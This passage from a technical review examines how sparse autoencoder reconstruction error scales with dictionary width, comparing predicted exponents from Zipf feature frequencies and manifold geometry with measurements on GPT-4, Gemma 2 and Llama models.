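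Bhalla and colleagues also found that similarity of direction is a poor guide to which latents belong to the same manifold. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures) and tried to recover the groups. Measures of which latents fire together recovered them, but cosine similarity did not. The test covered only nine latents, but the result is consistent with the geometry.

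Their main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B measured how many latents an SAE uses to represent a known manifold. They trained five types of SAE, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation space has dimensions, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Among the latents for years, some fired at ten-year intervals, apparently for the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the work was done, gives another example. One latent fires at the cold end of the temperature manifold and another at the hot end.

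Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern dilution. It lies between compact capture, in which a few latents act as axes for the whole manifold, and shattering, in which each latent covers a separate piece. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, shattering appeared when the number of active latents $k$ was low, compact capture appeared near $k = 4$, and dilution appeared at higher $k$. If the same holds in language models, $\beta$ depends on $k$, and the width exponent could change with $k$ even though feature frequencies do not.

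Dilution contradicts the premise of one latent per feature and suggests that real SAEs do not simply learn a set of axes. But the pathological regime requires the number of latents on a manifold to keep growing with dictionary size, and nobody has measured this growth. Some concepts also have a natural limit, such as the days of the week, which seven latents could cover completely.

The allocation formula predicts that the number of latents on a feature grows as its frequency to the power $1/(1+\beta)$, which is always below 1. Song and colleagues measured a power of 1.4, so training can concentrate latents on common structure more strongly than the formula predicts. But they measured it on clusters of separate features, not manifolds, so the formula need not apply.

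Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime, because they don't know the frequencies of the true features or the shapes of real manifolds. They say their paper frames the question more than it answers it.

### Geometry and scaling across layers

Zaher and colleagues give geometry a larger role, arguing that the overall shape of the activations determines how fast the error falls with width. Their account does not use feature frequencies. As evidence, they report that the width exponent varies greatly between layers of the same model and that measures of shape predict this variation.

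They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs to estimate the width exponent at 50 active latents for each of the 68 layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they also calculated four geometric measures from about 50,000 activation vectors. The two most important are intrinsic dimension and curvature. They estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. They estimated curvature by fitting one flat surface to each vector's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measuring how much more variance the second surface missed.

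The exponent was smaller in layers with higher curvature. Curvature alone predicted the exponent of a layer left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 in Gemma 2 2B.

Leaving out a single layer is an easy test, because neighbouring layers are very similar. Zaher and colleagues therefore also left out blocks of adjacent layers, along with the layers bordering each block. The table shows the resulting $R^2$ values. A negative value means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average.

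| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in the network (best of five curves) | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometry therefore predicts unseen blocks much better than depth does. A regression fitted to one model also predicted the exponents of the other, with an $R^2$ above 0.9 in both directions. In their ICML abstract, Zaher and colleagues take this as a sign of a transferable geometric law, although both models belong to the same family and their SAEs come from the same project.

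The exponents are less certain than these correlations. At most layers, each exponent is a slope between only two widths (16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger one). Google also trained the SAEs with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those in the next group, with up to 524,000, on 8 billion. Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4 that the tokens needed for convergence grow as $N^{0.65}$. By that rule, the SAEs with 128,000 latents needed nearly four times as many tokens as those with 16,000, but they got only twice as many. Undertraining the wide SAEs makes the slope look too shallow, perhaps more so in layers that are harder to learn.

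Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at three layers of the 2B model. Across those layers, the slope fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, but the exponent fitted with a floor stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. Curvature therefore seems to predict the slope mainly because more curved layers have higher floors.

### Separating dimension from curvature

In real layers, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together. To separate them, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, 13 of them exactly flat, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and independently chosen amounts of bending. They trained TopK SAEs on each manifold separately, with 32 active latents and 256 to 4,096 total latents, using the same stopping rule at every width.

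Intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation between manifolds in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. These percentages exclude the flat manifolds, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly, and manifolds with six or fewer intrinsic dimensions, for which 32 active latents can follow most of the bending.

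Each SAE here reconstructed only one manifold, so the experiment measures per-feature loss curves like those of Michaud and colleagues. It also covers the exception they mention. The synthetic manifolds bend through many of the 128 dimensions, so 32 active latents cannot serve as axes for the whole shape. Enlarging the dictionary therefore continues to lower the reconstruction error itself, which tiling the circle does not do.

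Zaher and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the mismatch between a curved manifold and the flat surface spanned by a few latents. In an appendix they argue that some of this error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. That seems too strong for a single manifold, because an unlimited dictionary could contain a latent pointing at almost every point on it. In their conclusion they say, more cautiously, that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the range they can test.

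### Could frequency explain the layers too?

Feature frequencies could also explain differences between layers. All layers process the same text, but an early layer may mostly represent individual words and a later one grammar or topics. The frequencies of these features could fall at different rates, in which case the tail exponent $\alpha$ and the slope of the loss would vary with depth. Zaher and colleagues compare geometry with depth but not with any measure of feature frequency, so their results do not rule this out.

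In the 2B model, the exponents above the floor are nearly constant, which fits a simple version of this account where $\alpha$ is about the same in every layer and only the floor changes. Something else, possibly curvature, would have to explain the floor. But three layers are too few to establish that the exponent is constant, and in the 9B model the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension had the lowest exponent, as the geometric account predicts.

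The geometric measures may also partly reflect feature frequencies. Suppose every feature is a single straight direction. A vector's 30 nearest neighbours will mostly share its active features, while the 200 nearest will include more vectors with other features active. These extra vectors add variance in new directions, so the estimated curvature can be positive even though nothing is curved. Likewise, a layer with more features active at once will tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension. Applying the same measures to synthetic data made only of straight features with known frequencies could test this.

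Either manifold geometry or a Zipf law could also explain the size of the exponents. The intrinsic dimension is about 15 to 26 at the six layers with fitted floors. If the activations at each layer formed a single manifold, Brill's rate for linear pieces, 4 divided by the intrinsic dimension, would give exponents between 0.15 and 0.27, close to the slopes measured without a floor. A Zipf law with a suitable $\alpha$ would fit those slopes equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an estimate of $\alpha$ for each layer that does not come from the loss curve.

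## Predicted and measured exponents compared

The derivation predicts that an SAE's loss falls with width as a power law whose exponent is the tail exponent $\alpha$. Testing this requires measuring the width exponent from loss curves and estimating $\alpha$ from a separate source, both for the same activations. Published width exponents range from about 0.1 to 0.5. The firing frequencies of latents, the usual stand-in for feature frequencies, suggest that $\alpha$ is 0.2 or less, and negative in some SAEs.

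### The fit for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs to convergence on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They fitted a single formula to the error across dictionary sizes $N$ and numbers of active latents $k$:

$$L(N,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln N - 0.042\ln k\,\ln N} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term is the loss floor. Collecting the parts of the first term that contain $\ln N$ gives the width exponent:

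$$a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k.$$

The table shows what the formula implies for three values of $k$.

| Active latents $k$ | Width exponent $a(k)$ | Loss floor | Error at a million latents | Extra width needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 180 times |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 46 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 23 times |

If these exponents were $\alpha$, the Zipf exponent of GPT-4's features would be between 1.13 and 1.22. But the frequencies of GPT-4's features can't depend on how many latents an SAE can activate, so at most one row can show the true $\alpha$.

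In every row, the floor makes up more than half of the error at a million latents. Subtracting it changes the slope at that size for $k = 50$ from about $-0.08$ to $-0.18$.

### Width exponents from other studies

In April 2024, Anthropic studied how SAE loss depends on compute by training SAEs on a four-layer model with different numbers of latents and training steps, then looking for the lowest loss at each compute budget. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. An exponent from such a study is not comparable with $a(k)$, because compute grows with the product of latents and steps, and the penalty adds its own floor to the loss.

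Covering the first $N$ features takes data proportional to $N^{1+\alpha}$, so computation grows as $N^{2+\alpha}$. The derivation therefore implies that the loss above the floor should fall with computation at the exponent $\alpha/(2+\alpha)$, which is about 0.08 for $\alpha = 0.18$ and 0.2 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Even if the theory were exactly right, the exponent for computation would be much smaller than the one for width.

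At $k = 50$ and the same relative depth, Zaher and colleagues' exponents for Gemma 2 came within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, which Zaher and colleagues describe as suggestive of a similarity across architectures. However, they fitted the Gemma exponents without a floor, while 0.181 comes from a fit with one. Over the widths they used, the GPT-4 formula with its floor included has a slope of only about $-0.10$, so the loss falls about one and a half times as steeply for Gemma as for GPT-4. The three layers of Gemma 2 2B for which they could fit a floor had exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, more than twice the GPT-4 value.

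A small change in the assumed floor can change the exponent greatly. The table gives the overall exponent for Koriagin and colleagues' four SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, with 16 to 128 thousand latents, after subtracting different floors from the SAEs' unexplained variance.

| Assumed floor | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.24 | 0.47 |

With a floor of 0.22, the four points lie almost exactly on a straight line on log-log axes. With a floor of 0.15 or 0.24, the line bends slightly, but small differences between training runs could produce this bend. The data are therefore compatible with both an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and an $\alpha$ of nearly 0.5.

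### How often latents fire

If every latent captured exactly one feature, each latent would fire as often as its feature occurs. A plot of firing frequency against rank would then have a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$. The table gives the measured slopes and the $\alpha$ each would imply.

| SAEs | Measured slope | Implied $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about −1.0 | about 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, early layer, 16,000 to 65,000 latents | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
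| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 |

The first row comes from *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024), which analysed SAEs released by Gao and colleagues. The latents' firing frequencies fit a shifted Zipf law, $(i+q)^{-s}$, with $s \approx 1.0$ and $q \approx 6.8$. The fit was very close between ranks 100 and 20,000 ($R^2 = 0.996$), but rarer latents fired less often than the curve predicts.

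Peter and Søgaard, whose measurements are in the second row, also found a sharp fall among the rarest latents. Ayonrinde suggests that training causes it. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates, so it becomes less useful and fires even less, until it dies. If so, the steep end of the curve results from how SAEs train rather than from how often rare features occur.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on models that turn texts into vectors for retrieval. The latents' frequencies in a large collection of passages were roughly Zipfian. A group of latents at the top was extremely common, and after it the frequencies fell less steeply than word frequencies do. Word frequencies fall with a slope near $-1$, so this too suggests an $\alpha$ around zero or below.

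### The 2025 reading of the Gemma Scope slopes

Michaud and colleagues measured the two Gemma Scope slopes between ranks 100 and 10,000 and mistakenly interpreted them as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, those values would require slopes of $-1.5$ to $-1.7$, and none of the measurements above is close to that.

When $\alpha$ is negative, the derivation gives no power law. The predicted loss curve steepens with width, whereas measured curves flatten. For a Zipf exponent of 0.74 and 31 million features, the predicted local slope would be about $-0.04$ at 10,000 latents, $-0.08$ at 100,000 and $-0.18$ at a million.

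The error also affects the paper's main question, whether SAEs are in the pathological regime, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and common manifolds take up most of the latents. If $\alpha$ is only 0.1, this can happen only for manifolds with $\beta$ below 0.1, and if $\alpha$ is negative, it cannot happen for any positive $\beta$. Taken at face value, the latent frequencies make the pathological regime less likely than the paper's discussion suggests.

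Michaud and colleagues offer a second estimate, which they call highly speculative. If SAE features are the quanta of the quantization model, a language model's loss should fall with its number of parameters at the same exponent $\alpha$. Two studies of language models, from 2020 and 2022, found exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. One difference is that only the second included a constant floor in its fit, so the problem of the floor arises here too. The range includes every value in the GPT-4 table, but it is too wide to test the prediction well. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 20,000 times as many latents at 0.07 and about 8 times as many at 0.34.

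### SAEs that impose a Zipf law

Some SAEs have Zipf-distributed latents by design. In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs, each latent fires on a preset number of tokens in every batch, and these numbers follow a Zipf curve with an exponent of exactly 1. Ayonrinde also adds a training loss for "dying" latents, which are those in the rarest quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts. This loss trains them to reconstruct what the SAE has missed, which pushes the frequencies towards the curve. Because training imposes the Zipf law, finding it in these SAEs would not be evidence for one in the language model.

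The same caution applies to synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* cites Ayonrinde's paper and the 2023 quantization paper, among others, to support its default Zipf distribution, but neither of these two observed the frequencies of a language model's features. Ayonrinde's paper measured the frequencies of latents, and the quantization paper assumed a power law to derive its results.

### Two models with both measurements

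For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde's slope implies an $\alpha$ of about zero, but Zaher and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues measured a width exponent of about 0.26 on the same model. For Gemma 2 2B, the latent frequencies imply an $\alpha$ of at most 0.2, while the width exponents fitted with a floor are close to 0.4. In both cases, the loss falls faster with width than the latent frequencies imply.

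The comparison is rough because the measurements within each pair come from different SAEs and, for Gemma at least, from different layers. The derivation concerns the error that a larger dictionary can remove, so the right exponent to compare is the one above the floor. This choice matters for Gemma, because leaving the floor out of the fit would lower the width exponents to between 0.12 and 0.23, which overlaps with the prediction.

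### Why latent frequencies can mislead

The loss exponent depends on features that have no latent yet, but firing frequencies can be measured only for features that already have one. Estimating $\alpha$ from these frequencies therefore assumes that the same power law holds for features that the dictionary does not yet include.

The latents also may not match features one to one. Absorption, latents for combinations of features, and tiling all change firing frequencies. Suppose feature frequencies follow a Zipf law with an exponent of 1.18, every feature has $\beta = 1$, and only one of a feature's latents fires at a time. By the allocation formula for manifolds, the most common feature gets about 180 latents in a dictionary of 16,000 and about 270 in one of 32,000. These latents share the feature's occurrences, which flattens the top of the ranking. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the latents'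 frequencies would fall with a slope of about $-1.0$ in the smaller SAE, $-0.9$ in the larger one and only $-0.3$ in an SAE with a million latents, although the features' slope is $-1.18$ throughout.

Wider SAEs also have shallower slopes in the measurements. The difference between the two Gemma Scope SAEs is somewhat larger than in this example and could have other causes, but the example shows that a shallow slope for latents is compatible with a positive $\alpha$ for features.

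### One frequency curve for every width

Under the simple derivation, an SAE with 32,000 latents should capture the same first 16,000 features as an SAE half its size, so the two should have identical latent frequencies over those ranks. The Gemma Scope slopes of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$ contradict this. If the two curves agreed at rank 100, they would differ by a factor of about 2.2 at rank 10,000.

Under the usual experimental designs, SAEs of different sizes can't share one curve of firing frequency against rank. In a TopK SAE, exactly $k$ latents fire on every token, so the latents' firing frequencies must add up to $k$. If a small SAE and a large one have the same $k$ and the same frequencies over the small one's ranks, those frequencies already add up to $k$, and the large SAE's extra latents can never fire.

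Peter and Søgaard raised $k$ in proportion to width, from 64 to 128 to 256, which causes the opposite problem. On a shared curve, doubling the number of latents would have to double the sum of their frequencies, but the added latents are all rarer than the existing ones, so they cannot contribute as much.

Under the derivation, the number of active latents should grow slowly with width. With the shifted Zipf law from the earlier example, where $\alpha = 0.18$ and about 82 features are active on an average token, a dictionary of 16,000 latents would have about 47 active at a time, one of 128,000 about 58, and one of a million about 65. A fair test of the shared curve would let the number of active latents grow this way, for instance with an L0 penalty of constant weight.

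### Dependence on the number of active latents

Fixing $k$ also affects the loss. If all features had the same size, widening the dictionary of an SAE with $k = 32$ would not reduce its loss once 32 captured features were active on nearly every token, so the width exponent would be zero.

Real features differ in size, so a new latent can still help by replacing a weaker one. Suppose a token contains two captured features of sizes 3 and 2, and a missing feature of size 2.5. With $k = 2$, a latent for the missing feature replaces the one for the feature of size 2 and lowers the squared error by $6.25 - 4 = 2.25$. With $k = 3$, all three latents can be active, so the error falls by the full 6.25. If the missing feature had size 1, adding a latent for it would not reduce the error with $k = 2$.

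Wider dictionaries have more captured features competing for the same $k$ places, so this competition should reduce the latents' contributions by a larger proportion as width grows. That should make the loss curve shallower, whereas a constant proportion would change only the level of the loss. The effect should be largest when $k$ is small, which matches the GPT-4 fit, where the exponent rises with $k$.

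On this account, every measured $a(k)$ is below $\alpha$, and the exponent should level off at $\alpha$ once $k$ is large enough to include all the active features. The exponent in the GPT-4 formula does not level off, but Gao and colleagues restrict the formula to small $k$. If this were the only distortion, $\alpha$ for GPT-4 would be at least 0.22.

A fixed $k$ also creates a floor, but it doesn't explain the size of the fitted floor very well. If 82 equally large features were active, the floor would be about 80% of the variance at $k = 16$ and would nearly vanish at $k = 128$. In the GPT-4 fit, the floor falls only from 0.21 to 0.18. Either a few features account for most of each activation vector and very many weak features account for the rest, or most of the floor has another cause.

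### Error that does not shrink with width

The derivation predicts almost no floor in the reconstruction error, but every careful fit seems to require one. Zaher and colleagues compared the usual formula with three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, at the six Gemma layers with enough widths. The usual formula was competitive at all six and the best at five by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

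A floor in a fit could be a part of the error that falls very slowly. Gao and colleagues found that the error on pure Gaussian noise falls as a power of width, with an exponent of about 0.04. At that rate, a million latents would leave only about 15% less error than 16,000 do, so such a component would be hard to tell from a constant over the usual range of widths. The derivation does not cover this kind of noise because it is not a sum of rare features.

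Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this component in trained SAEs. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation vector. A linear map can pick out directions for which the SAE has no latents, so the part of the error it predicts, which they call linear error, plausibly contains the missing features. They call the remainder nonlinear error. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, with lower values for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

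In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAE width grew at a fixed number of active latents, so nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error. In other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, but those layers had too few SAEs to confirm this.

Engels and colleagues then fitted a power law with a floor to the total error of SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of the 9B model. The fitted floor was higher than the constant nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide SAE. They therefore divided the total error into three parts: error from features the SAE has not yet learned, which falls with width, linear error that remains at any width, and nonlinear error. The derivation covers only the error from unlearned features. The division assumes that the power law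 still holds, and the nonlinear error stays constant, beyond the widths they measured.

Several tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each component. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are small but consistent with their account.

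Another experiment tested whether a poor encoder causes the nonlinear error. It kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of the same number of latents. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so interference that misleads the encoder is probably not the main source of the nonlinear error.

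Large SAEs also tend to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. The derivation predicts some of this, because any feature missing from a large dictionary is also missing from a small one. An error that stays constant as the dictionary grows, but is larger on some tokens than on others, would have the same effect.

### Training time and larger subject models

The number of training tokens needed doesn't match the theory either. It should grow as $N^{1+\alpha}$, but for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAEs it grew only as $N^{0.65}$. With $\alpha = 0.18$, a dictionary 64 times as wide should need about 135 times as many tokens, but the measured trend gives only about 15 times as many. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend cannot continue, because the training signal per latent would shrink towards zero. They treated an SAE as converged once its loss had nearly stopped improving, which can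 happen while its rarest latents are still poorly trained. If this undertraining affects the widest SAEs most, the measured exponents are too low.

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on models of several sizes that share GPT-4's design. SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and had worse width exponents.

A finite list of features could explain this. A larger model probably has more features, and the loss curve is shallower when the list extends further past the number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.18$ and 100,000 latents, the slope would be about $-0.32$ for a model with 10 million features and $-0.22$ for one with a billion, even if the common features had the same frequencies in both.

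Another possibility is that larger models have more features active on each token. A fixed $k$ would then cover a smaller share of them, which should lower the exponent just as reducing $k$ does. Raising $k$ along with the size of the subject model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Different causes of the same exponent

Even a close match between a predicted and a measured exponent would not establish the cause. The table lists five situations in which the loss above any floor has a slope of about $-0.18$ at a million latents. The first four slopes come from the formulas for one latent per feature, and the last comes from Brill's rate for a single manifold.

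| Structure of the activations | Slope at 10,000 latents | Slope at a million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Endless list of features, Zipf exponent 1.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3.3 billion features, Zipf exponent 1.1 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| 260 million features, Zipf exponent 1 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| 31 million features, Zipf exponent 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| One manifold with 22 intrinsic dimensions, no Zipf law | −0.18 | −0.18 |

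The same slope also results from an $\alpha$ of 0.1 if the mean squared size of features falls with rank as a power law with exponent 0.08, or from an $\alpha$ of 0.5 if manifolds with $\beta = 0.18$ take up most of the latents.

Measuring over a wide range of widths would distinguish some of these cases, but not the first and last rows, which have the same slope at every width. Uncertainty about the floor also makes the other cases harder to distinguish.

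A stronger test is to change something that doesn't affect feature frequencies and see whether the exponent stays the same. The exponent changes with the number of active latents. It also changes with the SAE's activation function. Gao and colleagues found that with 128 active latents, the error falls more steeply with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. Both kinds of SAE reconstruct the same activations, so at least one of the two slopes must differ from $-\alpha$.
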